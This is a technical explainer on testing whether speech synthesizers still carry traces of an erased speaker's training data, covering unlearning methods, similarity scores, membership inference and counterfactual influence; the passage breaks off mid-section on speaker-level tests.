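# Likelihood and membership-inference tests for an erased speaker's training data in speech synthesizers

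## How speech synthesizers are trained and what erasing a voice means

A speech synthesizer is a program that turns written text into spoken audio. Current synthesizers are neural networks, which store what they learn from training recordings in their weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The recordings come from real people, sometimes thousands, and not all of them want a machine that can talk in their voice. When someone objects, the developer can alter the system until it no longer imitates that person, then announce that the voice is gone. It is easy to check the system's output by requesting the voice and listening. But even if the system fails to produce the voice, its weights may still carry the influence of the person's recordings, and nobody can find that influence by reading through the numbers.

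An idea from privacy research offers a way to look for any remaining influence of an erased speaker, a person whose recordings were in the training data and whose voice the developer has since tried to remove. Neural networks tend to predict their own training data better than new data. An auditor can therefore compare how well the synthesizer predicts new recordings of the erased speaker with how well it predicts comparable recordings of unseen speakers, who contributed nothing to the training data. If the erased speaker's recordings are easier to predict, some influence may remain. Apparently no one has published this comparison for a synthesizer after an erasure, so the evidence has to come from related cases. The two main families of synthesizer also learn to predict different things, so what the auditor measures depends on the synthesizer.

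### What the two families learn to predict

Codec language models learn to predict speech as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a chatbot predicts text. The tokens come from a codec, a compression program for audio. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with VALL-E, a Microsoft system trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 readers. Its codec splits each second of audio into 75 frames and represents each frame with eight tokens, each from a list of 1,024, so ten seconds of speech become 6,000 tokens. The first token in a frame carries most of the information, including speaker identity, and each later token corrects the error left by the earlier ones.

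VALL-E splits the prediction between two networks. One predicts the first code of every frame, in order, from the phonemes of the text (its speech sounds) and all the codes that came before. The other predicts the remaining seven layers of codes, and also receives a three-second clip of the same speaker. To clone a voice, a user supplies the new text, a short recording of the voice (the voice prompt), and the recording's transcript. The network that predicts the first codes then continues from where the prompt stops.

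XTTS-v2 is the downloadable release of a multilingual system that Casanova, Davis and colleagues described in *XTTS* (2024). It uses a single code per frame, at about 21.5 frames a second. A transformer network predicts the codes from the text and from 32 vectors that a smaller module computes from the voice prompt. According to *Accent Vector* (2026), a study that uses XTTS to control accents, the training penalty is cross-entropy, which grows as the probability that the network assigned to the correct code shrinks. A decoder then builds the audio from the transformer's internal state and a separate numerical summary of the voice, rather than directly from the codes. This matters for any later test because the prediction of codes is only part of how a voice gets into the audio.

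Diffusion systems work on a mel-spectrogram instead of tokens. A mel-spectrogram is a grid of numbers that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. During training, a program adds random noise to a real spectrogram and the network learns to predict that noise. During synthesis, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step. *Grad-TTS* (Popov, Vovk and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, which takes text but no voice prompt. It was trained on about 24 hours of one woman's recordings and can produce only her voice.

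Flow matching is a closely related method. The network receives a point on a straight line between a sample of random noise and a real spectrogram, and learns to predict the direction toward the real data. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) combines this with hiding a stretch of the recording, usually 70 to 100 percent of it, and training the network to predict the hidden part from any surrounding audio and the full transcript. The network can then imitate a voice if the voice prompt comes first and the new sentence is treated as the gap to fill.

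*F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu et al., 2024) keeps Voicebox's training task but simplifies the text input. Voicebox requires an alignment of speech sounds to audio frames, whereas F5-TTS takes plain characters padded to the length of the audio. Both systems withhold the surrounding audio for a share of the training examples, so they can also speak without a voice prompt, in whatever voice the starting noise leads to.

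Some systems combine the two families. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that turns text into 25 speech tokens a second, which carry mainly content and delivery, and a flow-matching network that turns the tokens into a spectrogram. Timbre, the colour of a particular voice, enters at the flow-matching stage through the voice prompt and a numerical summary of the speaker. The team removed that summary from the language model, partly to stop information from leaking into it. An auditor therefore has two networks to test. The flow-matching network probably holds traces of how a person sounds, and the language model traces of how the person talks, but this is a guess based on the design and nobody has measured it.

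### Imitation without training, and how to score it

All of these systems except Grad-TTS perform zero-shot synthesis, which means they imitate a voice from a few seconds of reference audio without training on that voice. Wang and colleagues tested VALL-E only on people absent from its training data, and its successor, described in *VALL-E 2* (2024), reached human parity on two standard test sets. A good imitation of a person's voice is therefore not evidence that the system was trained on that person's recordings.

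Researchers measure how closely an imitation matches a speaker's voice with a speaker similarity score. A separate network, built to verify who is speaking, converts each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for clips of the same person. The score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the generated speech and the real speaker's speech, and ranges from −1 to 1. In the VALL-E experiments, pairs of real recordings of the same person averaged 0.754, and VALL-E's imitations averaged 0.580. When the network that generates the first codes was given no voice prompt, the score fell to 0.236.

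These scores are hard to compare between papers. Casanova and colleagues used a different embedding network, under which genuine recordings score 0.895, so XTTS's 0.642 can't be compared directly with VALL-E's 0.580. Even with the same network, the score depends on the choice of reference. Le and colleagues point out that VALL-E's published scores compare the output with a prompt that had already passed through the codec. When the output is compared with the original recording instead, one of those scores drops from 0.508 to 0.452. Every variant of the score measures the synthesizer's output and does not measure its weights.

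### Retraining, altering the weights, and steering

The most thorough way to erase a speaker is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on everything except that person's recordings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this exact unlearning in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. The deleted recordings cannot influence the retrained model, so it is the standard for judging methods that need less computation. As far as the training data goes, an erasure has worked if the altered model behaves like the retrained one. However, a retrained zero-shot system can still imitate the person from a prompt. When Kim and colleagues retrained Voicebox, the similarity score fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. Retraining also takes a lot of computation: Chen and colleagues needed more than a week on eight A100 processors to train the base version of F5-TTS, and a developer would have to repeat the training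 for each new request.

Methods that need less computation alter the weights of the existing model. A developer can continue training on the remaining speakers and hope that the model loses the erased speaker's voice, or can run the training in reverse on the erased speaker's recordings, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. Kim and colleagues propose a more targeted method called teacher-guided unlearning. The original model generates a sentence without a voice prompt, so the voice is random. A copy of the model is then trained to produce that random-voiced version whenever the prompt comes from the erased speaker, while ordinary training on the other speakers continues so that the copy can still reproduce their voices.

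The procedure targets the model's output after a certain prompt. Kim and colleagues report that it also works on a speaker who was never in the training data, where there was nothing to remove. It is safer to call such a result suppression, because the model stops producing the voice whether or not the recordings still influence it.

Suppressing a voice doesn't require changing the model's weights. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) instead alters the internal activations of F5-TTS while it generates speech. The method averages the activations over clips from 30 other speakers and finds the direction in which the erased speaker's activations differ from that average. At the layers and steps where the speaker stands out, it subtracts 1.2 times the activations' component along that direction, which moves the output away from the person's voice. Because the weights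 are unchanged, anyone who runs them without this subtraction gets the original model, and a loss test on them would return the same value as before.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether given data was in its training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed a method for classifiers, which are models that sort records into categories. The method uses the fact that models often behave differently on the data they were trained on. The researchers trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using training sets they knew, and then trained another classifier to distinguish the shadow models' responses to training records from their responses to other records. The method reached a median accuracy of 94 percent against models that Google's commercial service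 had trained on 10,000 shopping records, and 74 percent against Amazon's.

Membership inference is usually explained by overfitting, in which a model picks up the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) formalized this as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker gets a record from the training set or a new one from the same population, and the attacker, who can query the model, has to guess which. Yeom and colleagues found that overfitting is enough to give the attacker an advantage but is not necessary, since they also constructed a training procedure whose models hardly overfit and still reveal membership. A small gap between a model's loss on training data and its loss on new data is therefore some evidence against a leak, but it does not rule one out.

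Neither of those studies dealt with voices. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to synthesizers that a developer has fine-tuned on a private set of recordings. They report that their test for whether a speaker was in that set has an AUC above 0.80 in every setting they tried. AUC needs some explanation because most results in this field are reported that way.

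### AUC and the cost of a false alarm

A membership test gives each speaker or recording a score, with higher scores pointing towards membership. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold, so AUC is convenient when no single threshold has been chosen. A verdict on a particular developer requires a threshold, and the test is then judged by its true positive rate (the share of members it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). Researchers often fix the false positive rate at a low value, such as 1 percent, and report the resulting true positive rate.

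Two tests can have the same AUC but very different detection rates when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose an auditor tries two tests on 100 speakers from the training data and 100 unseen speakers. Test A scores 40 of the training speakers above every unseen speaker and ranks everyone else at random. Test B scores 40 of the unseen speakers below every training speaker and ranks everyone else at random. Both have an AUC of about 0.70, because each test ranks 4,000 of the 10,000 pairs of training and unseen speakers correctly for certain and about half of the other 6,000 by chance. If the auditor allows one false alarm among the 100 unseen speakers, a false positive rate of 1 percent, Test A identifies about 41 of the training speakers and Test B about 3.

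An auditor who wants to accuse a developer of leaving traces behind needs something like Test A. To identify half of the trained speakers with Test B, the auditor would have to loosen the threshold until the test also flagged about 30 of the 100 unseen speakers. At that threshold, the auditor would wrongly accuse nearly a third of the developers who had removed every trace.

A clean result from Test B at the 1 percent setting does almost nothing to clear a developer, because about 97 of the 100 trained speakers would also get one. Even Test A gives 59 of them a clean result. No trained speaker's Test B score was among the 40 lowest, however, so a score that low does count in the developer's favour.

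## Why a low similarity score does not show that training data was removed

Developers who erase a voice usually report the speaker similarity score before and after, but a large drop does not prove that they removed the influence of the person's recordings. A synthesizer can learn to produce a different voice when prompted with that person's voice while retaining what it learned from the recordings. A high score does not prove that the developer trained on someone's recordings either, because a zero-shot synthesizer can imitate voices that were not in its training data.

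There is strong evidence that a synthesizer can imitate a speaker it was not trained on. The evidence that it can stop imitating a speaker but retain what it learned from their recordings is conclusive for erasure methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and only indirect for methods that change them.

### Imitating people the model never heard

When Lee and colleagues gave F5-TTS voice prompts from ten people in its training corpus, the output averaged a similarity of 0.657. Prompts from ten people in a corpus it had not trained on averaged 0.668. Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, found much the same with StyleTTS2, a diffusion-based synthesizer, which scored 0.88 on 15 speakers from its training data and 0.90 on 15 unseen speakers. (The two studies' scores are not on the same scale.)

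Each of these comparisons is between different groups of people, and some voices are easier to copy than others. Kim and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, keeping the people the same and changing the training data. They trained Voicebox on LibriHeavy, a corpus of about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 speakers, and chose ten speakers at random from those with a moderate amount of audio. The ten had about 20 minutes each, together roughly one part in 15,000 of the corpus. For evaluation, the team used five minutes per speaker that they had excluded from the erasure training, though apparently not from the original training. For each test sentence, they gave the model a three-second prompt from another recording of the same person.

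For these ten speakers, the score fell only from 0.708 to 0.687 after retraining. Pairs of genuine recordings average 0.66 when they come from the same person and 0.09 when they come from different people. So a model that had never trained on these ten speakers still copied their voices about as closely as their own recordings would match each other.

The original model scored higher on the ten speakers (0.708) than on speakers from LibriSpeech (0.649), a corpus that shares no speakers with LibriHeavy. Most of this gap is not a trace of training on the ten, because the model retrained without them shows a similar one (0.687 against 0.643). The gaps differ by 0.015, and with only one training run per model, a difference that small could come from the random starting weights.

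A synthesizer's output can still carry information about its training, since the test that Cai and colleagues built for fine-tuned synthesizers uses only generated speech.

### How Teacher-Guided Unlearning works

Kim and colleagues lowered the similarity score to 0.169 with Teacher-Guided Unlearning, which trains a copy of the model to answer an erased speaker's prompt in a random voice. The loss function determines what this training changes.

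Each training example from an erased speaker starts with a recording and its transcript, aligned frame by frame. The original model, acting as the teacher, speaks the transcript with no voice prompt. The result, x̄, has the same words and timing as the real recording but a random voice. A program then draws fresh random noise x₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the teacher's speech:

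w = (1 − t) x₀ + t x̄

(The full formula includes a small extra constant.) The copy being trained receives the mixture w, the transcript, and the erased speaker's recording with a stretch hidden. It predicts the direction from the noise to the teacher's speech, x̄ − x₀, and the forget loss is the squared error of that prediction over the hidden stretch. The surrounding audio is still the erased speaker's, but the target speech is in a stranger's voice instead of being the hidden part of the original recording, as it would be in ordinary training.

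The loss on everyone else's recordings is the ordinary flow-matching loss, and the two combine as

total loss = 0.2 × (loss on the other speakers) + 0.8 × (forget loss)

and erased speakers supply about a fifth of the examples. The main run took 145,000 steps, against 500,000 for the original training.

Sample-Guided Unlearning, a simpler method from the same paper, uses no teacher model. It joins a recording of an erased speaker to a recording of someone else, hides all of the second recording, and trains the model to fill it in. The model learns to follow the erased speaker's voice with another real person's. The method's weakness is that the model has context on only one side of the gap, whereas Voicebox normally fills a gap using context from both sides.

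Neither method trains the model to treat the person's recordings as a model retrained without them would. Teacher-Guided Unlearning should raise the loss on those recordings when the prompt also comes from the person, but its objective covers only that case. It does not directly train the model to remove information about the person that plays no part in responding to such a prompt.

### What the other methods did to the score

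Kim and colleagues compared their methods with several older ones. The word error rate in the table is the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong when it transcribes the output. Spk-ZRF measures randomness, as explained below.

| Model | Similarity, ten speakers | Similarity, LibriSpeech speakers | Word error rate, ten speakers | spk-ZRF, ten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 0.846 |
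| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 0.846 |
| Further training on everyone else | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 0.853 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 0.842 |
| KL divergence | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 0.810 |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 0.866 |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 0.871 |

Gradient ascent, or training in reverse, can make the model worse without any natural limit. The team tried four learning rates and still got a model that copied every speaker badly, and its word error rate was 6.1 percent on the LibriSpeech speakers as well.

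The KL method is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It pushes the altered model's predictions away from the original's on erased speakers and keeps them close on everyone else. Its similarity score of 0.179 is close to Teacher-Guided Unlearning's 0.169, but almost half the words are wrong, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to respond to erased speakers' prompts with noise. Similarity is low both when the output is another person's voice and when it is broken, so someone who sees only the score can't tell which happened.

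Teacher-Guided Unlearning clearly produced another voice. Its similarity score of 0.169 is about the same as for recordings of two different people. Twenty-five listeners also rated how alike the prompt and the output sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.44 to 1.28. The method works for stopping a model from imitating someone, at least on this model.

### Randomness and what it leaves out

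Kim and colleagues worried that an altered model might answer an erased speaker's prompt in a consistent way, for instance with the same voice shifted in pitch, which an attacker could shift back. Their measure, speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting or spk-ZRF, is meant to catch this. The altered model speaks each test sentence with the erased speaker's prompt, and the original model speaks it with no prompt, in a random voice. A speaker-verification network turns both clips into embeddings, and a softmax function rescales each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ, then gives the distance between them. The final score is

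spk-ZRF = 1 − (average divergence over all test sentences)

A score near 1 means that the altered model's voices resemble the original model's random ones.

The methods differ little. Every model in the table scores between 0.810 and 0.871, and Teacher-Guided Unlearning scores about 3 percent better than the original. The formula is also a doubtful measure of randomness. Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is convex, a model that always used one middling voice could on average be closer to a set of random voices than a model that used a new voice each time. It could therefore score better despite behaving in the way the measure is meant to detect. Kim and colleagues do have separate evidence of randomness, since their embedding plots show the output for erased speakers scattered among many voices.

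As a test of removal, spk-ZRF has more basic limits. It is calculated only from generated audio, so it doesn't measure how well the weights predict the person's real recordings. Despite the "Zero Retrain" in its name, it uses the original model, which was trained on those recordings, as its reference. In the table, the original model and the retrained model have the same spk-ZRF, 0.846, so the measure cannot distinguish a model trained on the ten speakers from one that was not.

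### Suppression and removal

Researchers who study text models also distinguish suppression from removal. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that treating the two as interchangeable leads to confusion about whether a method satisfies the law.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removal, and they define it with a formula. Training involves chance, so a training procedure yields a spread of possible models. A removal succeeds if the spread of altered models lies within some tolerance τ of the spread of models retrained without the data:

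Dist(altered models, retrained models) ≤ τ

Researchers may measure the distance in different ways, for instance by comparing weights or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues add that a lower score on the forbidden material is not always better, since a retrained model may do fairly well on it.

If we compare models by similarity score, the target for Kim and colleagues' ten speakers is 0.687, the score expected from a model that had never trained on them. The original model, with nothing removed, differs from that target by 0.021. The model altered by Teacher-Guided Unlearning differs from it by 0.518, about 25 times as much. Lowering the score is therefore not the same as making the model behave as if it had never trained on the person, though this result does not show that Teacher-Guided Unlearning left the training data's influence in place.

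Matching the retrained model's score, instead of aiming for a low one, can't certify erasure either, because a model's score may already be close to that target before the erasure begins. Further training on everyone else gave 0.675, which was close to the target, but so was the score without any further training. When Lee and colleagues repeated this kind of further training on F5-TTS for 52 hours on two processors, the score on the erased speakers went from 0.657 to 0.656.

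### Whether a suppressed model keeps what it learned

A similarity score can fall without any training data being removed. The most direct evidence is Kim and colleagues' test on a speaker from another corpus, LibriTTS, who was not in the training data. The original model's imitation of this speaker scored 0.678. Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered the score to 0.186 and Sample-Guided Unlearning to 0.157, while the word error rate barely changed. The drop was almost as large as for the ten speakers who were in the training data.

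To suppress the voice in this test, the developer had to give the model recordings of a speaker who was not in its original training data. Any trace of those recordings in the weights would therefore come from the suppression.

A second result suggests that suppression does leave information about the erased speakers in the weights. Kim and colleagues tested the altered model on LibriSpeech prompts whose similarity to some erased speaker's prompt was above 0.40. It still copied these voices, with a similarity of 0.622 against 0.637 for the original model. This benefits people who sound like an erased speaker, but it also means that the altered model distinguishes the erased speakers from people who sound somewhat like them. A model retrained without the ten erased speakers has no need to make that distinction, and it evidently does not suppress their voices, since it copies them with a similarity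 of 0.687. Successful suppression of this kind therefore seems to require some information about the erased speaker, though that information need not come from the original training.

Later work by an overlapping team shows how easily the suppression can be undone. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied Teacher-Guided Unlearning to Voicebox for one speaker at a time, as a developer would if removal requests arrived over months. The first speaker's similarity score fell from 0.721 to 0.164, but it rose to 0.612 after the team unlearned a second speaker without using any more of the first speaker's data. After they unlearned a third speaker, the second speaker's score rose from 0.198 to 0.546.

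This return shows that the suppression wore off, but not whether any trace of the first speaker's recordings had survived in the weights. Kim, Kang and colleagues explain that each new run includes ordinary training on the remaining speakers, which teaches the model to copy whatever prompt it gets, and nothing in the run preserves the earlier exception. The model then copies the first speaker as it would any unfamiliar speaker. Their remedy limits each update to 30 percent of the weights and blocks changes along directions that earlier erasures had used. It kept similarity below 0.2 for all the erased speakers over five requests, but that result also describes only the model's output.

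The same caution applies to an experiment in which Kim and colleagues acted as the attacker. They trained the altered model further on 15 minutes of audio from each of the ten speakers, and the similarity rose to 0.735, while the score on other people fell to 0.303. With one minute per speaker, the voices did not return. But the attacker in this test supplies the recordings and could use them to train almost any synthesizer. A test for leftover traces would have to train the retrained model on the same audio and check whether the altered model recovered the voices faster. The paper does not include that comparison.

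Studies of image models have tested more directly whether erased information remains inside the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 erasure methods on image classifiers by finding internal features specific to the erased category and amplifying them while the classifier ran. With most of the methods, the classifier could recognize the category again, so the features had survived in the middle layers and only the final decision had changed. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that some erasure methods for image generators steer the model away from a concept and others destroy it. By analogy, Teacher-Guided Unlearning could do either. Its 145,000 training steps, mostly on other people's speech, may well erase part of what the model learned from the ten speakers, but nobody has checked how much.

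### Lowering the score without touching the weights

TruS, the steering method that Lee and colleagues built for F5-TTS, lowers the similarity score without any training, so the lower score does not show that training data was removed. The score fell by 0.180 both for ten speakers from the training data (from 0.657 to 0.477) and for ten unseen speakers (from 0.668 to 0.488). Word error rates stayed low, at about 3.3 percent in each group.

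The weights and their losses do not change, so any influence of the ten people's recordings remains in full. The similarity score also depends on choices unrelated to the recordings. Lee and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which layers to steer, and the score for the same ten speakers ranged from 0.462 to 0.567. Averaging over 10 other speakers instead of 30 to find the steering direction gave 0.535.

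Settings also affect the similarity score of a model whose weights have been altered. Voicebox sharpens its output by exaggerating the difference between its prediction with a prompt and text and its prediction with neither. Kim and colleagues' altered model scored 0.169 on the erased speakers with this exaggeration at its usual strength and 0.265 with it turned off. An auditor and a developer could therefore report noticeably different scores for the same weights, even if both measured honestly.

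A method's reported strength can also vary between synthesizers. When Lee and colleagues re-implemented Teacher-Guided Unlearning on F5-TTS, it took 430 hours on two processors and lowered the similarity score for erased speakers only to 0.510, while the score for other speakers fell from 0.678 to 0.549. Sample-Guided Unlearning lowered the score for erased speakers to 0.106, but the score for other speakers was only 0.290, so the model had largely lost the ability to copy them too. Lee and colleagues also write that these methods cannot handle people outside the training data, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result on the LibriTTS speaker.

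### Suppressing one, fifteen and a hundred voices

Trachu and colleagues call what they do to StyleTTS2 "speaker poisoning" rather than "unlearning", and define the task as preventing the model from producing certain voices while it keeps producing all others. This definition accurately describes suppression, and their measure fits it. They compute an AUC from the similarity scores of generated speech, which is the chance that a clip made for a retained speaker resembles its prompt more closely than a clip made for a speaker on the forget list resembles its own. At 0.5 the system copies both groups equally well, and at 1 it copies every retained speaker better than any forgotten one. This AUC describes the model's output and shares only its arithmetic with the AUC of a membership test.

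For speakers from the training data, the unaltered model has an AUC of about 0.5, as it should. The team's most aggressive method trains the model towards representations from its original style encoder, the part that describes the voice in a prompt, and adds a penalty that pushes those representations away from the forgotten speakers. With one speaker to forget, it reaches an AUC of 0.95 but raises the word error rate on that speaker from 2.7 to 7.9 percent. The best AUC from any method that changes the weights is 0.77 with 15 speakers and 0.64 with 100, where several methods barely beat the unaltered model.

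The team also tested the unaltered model behind an ideal filter, which always detects when a prompt comes from someone on the list. With this filter, the model scored 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91 for lists of 1, 15 and 100 speakers. For the two longer lists, this was the best privacy score in the study, even though the model's weights had not changed. A realistic filter, which identifies speakers by comparing embeddings, achieved almost nothing.

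An average can also hide a close match to one speaker. Trachu and colleagues therefore report Forget Set Similarity, which compares the output with the speakers on the list and records both the average and the closest match. With 15 speakers, the average stays around 0.7 for every method, below the 0.86 at which their verification system accepts two clips as the same person. The closest match is 0.91 for every method and for the unaltered model. Since the ideal filter does no better, part of this may be chance resemblance among many voices. An earlier version of the paper, *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero Shot Text to Speech* (2026), described the results as strong privacy for up to 15 speakers. The revised version describes them as effective suppression and calls the worst-case leakage unresolved.

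In this study, speakers from the training data were harder to suppress than unseen speakers, which may be an effect of the training data. The best AUC was 0.95 for training speakers and 0.99 for unseen speakers when one speaker was suppressed, and 0.77 and 0.81 when fifteen were. All four weight-changing methods showed a difference in the same direction. Trachu and colleagues suggest that the model produces training speakers partly through direct optimization on their recordings and unseen speakers purely by generalizing. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups are different people, and the 0.81 comes from a model that got 18 percent of the words wrong on the forgotten speakers. A stronger test would suppress the same people in two models, one trained with their recordings and one without.

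### Four combinations of output and trace

Output can be similar or dissimilar to the speaker whether or not a trace of the recordings is present. Lee and colleagues' experiments with F5-TTS include all four combinations, using a single set of weights. In this table, "trace" means any influence the recordings had in training, however small.

| | Trace present (speakers in the training data) | Trace absent (unseen speakers) |
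|---|---|---|
| Similar output (steering off) | 0.657 | 0.668 |
| Less similar output (steering on) | 0.477 | 0.488 |

A similarity score measures how closely a synthesizer's output resembles a speaker's voice, but it can't establish whether the model retains traces of that speaker's training data. Kim and colleagues' retrained Voicebox produces similar output with no trace of the speaker's data. Their LibriTTS speaker scores only 0.186 after suppression, and the model has no trace of that speaker from its original training. The ten speakers erased by Teacher-Guided Unlearning certainly have low similarity too, but no published measurement shows whether traces of their data remain. A loss test is an attempt to detect such traces.

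A person whose voice a fraudster has cloned may reply that the columns don't matter to them because the imitation is what hurts, and that retraining would have left their voice fully clonable while suppression gives real protection. This is a good reply, and Kim and colleagues base their case for suppression on it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define terms that accommodate it. "Untraining" reverses the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" also removes the wider distribution they came from, which for a speaker would be the voice itself. Suppression also has a practical case. *SoK* (2025), a survey of erasure in language models, notes that true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and can damage the model.

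A narrator who withdraws consent to training, or who has a legal right to deletion, may instead object to a company continuing to benefit from the recordings, even if the product never speaks in that voice again. A similarity score can't resolve that objection. The fraud victim can reasonably ask for more than a single score taken on the day of the erasure. In Kim, Kang and colleagues' experiment, a single later request was enough to bring an erased voice back, so the developer would have to measure the similarity again after every update. If other people can run the weights, a developer using a method like TruS would also have to measure it with the steering off.

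## Membership of a recording and membership of a speaker

An auditor can run a loss test for an erased speaker on the clips the developer trained on or on new recordings of the same person. New recordings are better evidence of what the model learned about the voice. The choice also determines whether the auditor is testing for membership of a recording or of a speaker, which differ because a speaker can be in the training data even when a particular clip is not.

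### The two definitions

Record-level membership concerns one recording, x. If D is the set of training recordings, x is a member when x ∈ D. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) treats the tester's problem as a choice between two explanations of the model. Either it came from a training run that included x or from one that left x out, and the tester computes

Λ = p(model | trained with x) / p(model | trained without x)

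In practice, the tester measures only the model's loss on x, and trains shadow models of both kinds to learn what loss to expect from each.

For speaker-level membership, Chen, Zhang and Song (2023), in *SLMIA-SR*, give a definition that they wrote for speaker recognition systems but that fits any speech model. Let S be the set of people whose recordings are in the training data, and let v₁, …, v_N be some recordings of a person s. A speaker-level test is a function

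A(model, s, {v₁, …, v_N}) → 1 or 0

where 1 means "s is in S" and 0 means "s is not in S". The correct answer depends only on the person. The test recordings are evidence about that person, and none of them need have been in the training data. Chen and colleagues write r for the share of test recordings that were, and they want a test that works even when r = 0, because an outsider usually doesn't know r.

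Suppose a developer trains a synthesizer on 49 of the 50 chapters a narrator recorded. The fiftieth chapter is a non-member at the record level, but the narrator is a member at the speaker level.

### Why the recordings should be new

A model can predict a training clip well for two reasons. It may have memorised details of that clip, such as the exact words, a cough or the length of a pause. Or it may have learned how the person sounds and talks, which would also help it predict recordings it never trained on. Held-out recordings of the same person isolate this general knowledge, since the model could not have memorised them. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out clips for this reason when testing whether a speech recognizer has forgotten a speaker.

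A held-out clip isolates the speaker's membership only if it shares little besides the voice with the training recordings. If the developer trained on most of an audiobook chapter, a held-out clip from the same chapter shares its microphone, room and characters' names. A recording of a different text, made on another day, is safer.

The SLMIA-SR experiments indicate how much memorised clips can inflate a result. In one, the tester had ten clips per speaker and used only the similarity between the model's embeddings of those clips. The AUC was 0.961 when the model had trained on all ten clips and 0.759 when it had trained on none of them.

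After an erasure, testing the training clips can mislead in the other direction. Methods such as gradient ascent work on the person's original recordings, so they may raise the loss on those clips more than on the person's other speech. An auditor who finds an ordinary loss on the training clips has some evidence that the model no longer has them memorized, but doesn't know how well it predicts the person's other recordings. A developer who has honoured a deletion request may also no longer have the clips needed for the test.

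### From membership to influence

An erased speaker was a member of the training data, and no later change to the weights can alter that. Erasure can only reduce the influence of the speaker's recordings, so the auditor needs to define influence as well as membership.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define counterfactual memorization of a text document x as a model's expected accuracy on x when x was in the training data minus its expected accuracy on x when it was not. Each expectation is an average over many training runs, each with its own random subset of the data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition. A second quantity, counterfactual influence, measures how training on x affects the model's accuracy on another document. Feldman and Zhang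 (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had earlier estimated both quantities by training on random subsets.

To adapt counterfactual influence to speakers, replace the single document with all of a person's training recordings and measure the effect on the person's held-out speech. The order of subtraction flips because a better prediction has a lower loss:

influence of s = (expected loss on s's held-out speech when s was absent from training) − (expected loss when s was present)

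A positive value means that training on the person made the person's new speech easier to predict.

Suppose a developer trains a codec language model several times with a narrator's recordings and several times without them, then erases her from one of the models trained on them. The table gives invented values for the average loss per token, in natural-log units.

| Model (invented numbers) | Her training clips | Her held-out clips | Unseen speakers' clips |
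|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with her | 3.70 | 4.12 | 4.26 |
| Trained without her | 4.19 | 4.20 | 4.26 |
| After the erasure | 4.19 | 4.14 | 4.26 |

Her influence before the erasure is 4.20 − 4.12 = 0.08, so the model gives the correct token a probability about 8 percent higher than it would have without her data. On her training clips the difference is 0.49, most of which comes from memorization of those particular clips.

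After the erasure, the loss on the speaker's training clips is the same as in models never trained on them, so an auditor who tested only those clips would report that the erasure had fully succeeded. On her held-out clips, however, 0.06 of the original 0.08 difference in loss remains.

Comparing her with unseen speakers gives a different figure again. In the erased model, the loss on her held-out clips is 0.12 lower than on theirs, but only 0.06 of that gap is remaining influence from her training data. The other 0.06 also appears in models trained without her, because her voice is easy to predict. An auditor without a retrained model needs another way to correct for this.

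Estimating influence properly takes a lot of computation. For each corpus, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on random quarters of the data and reused them for every document. If the same method were applied to speakers, each person would be present in about 100 models and absent from about 300. Training 400 versions of F5-TTS one after another, at more than a week per run, would take nearly eight years, so a realistic audit would have one retrained model at best.

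### Speaker-level tests on other speech models

Cai and colleagues tested fine-tuned synthesizers for both recording and speaker membership, but most of the other evidence comes from models that recognize speakers or transcribe speech.

SLMIA-SR attacks speaker recognition systems, whose training pulls one person's embeddings together and pushes different people's apart. Chen and colleagues expected both effects to be stronger for people in the training data, and designed 103 measurements of these effects. They divided the speakers of three corpora into separate groups, trained each system on half the recordings of its training speakers, and kept the other half for testing. They used a shadow model to train a small neural network to predict from the measurements whether a speaker was in the training data.

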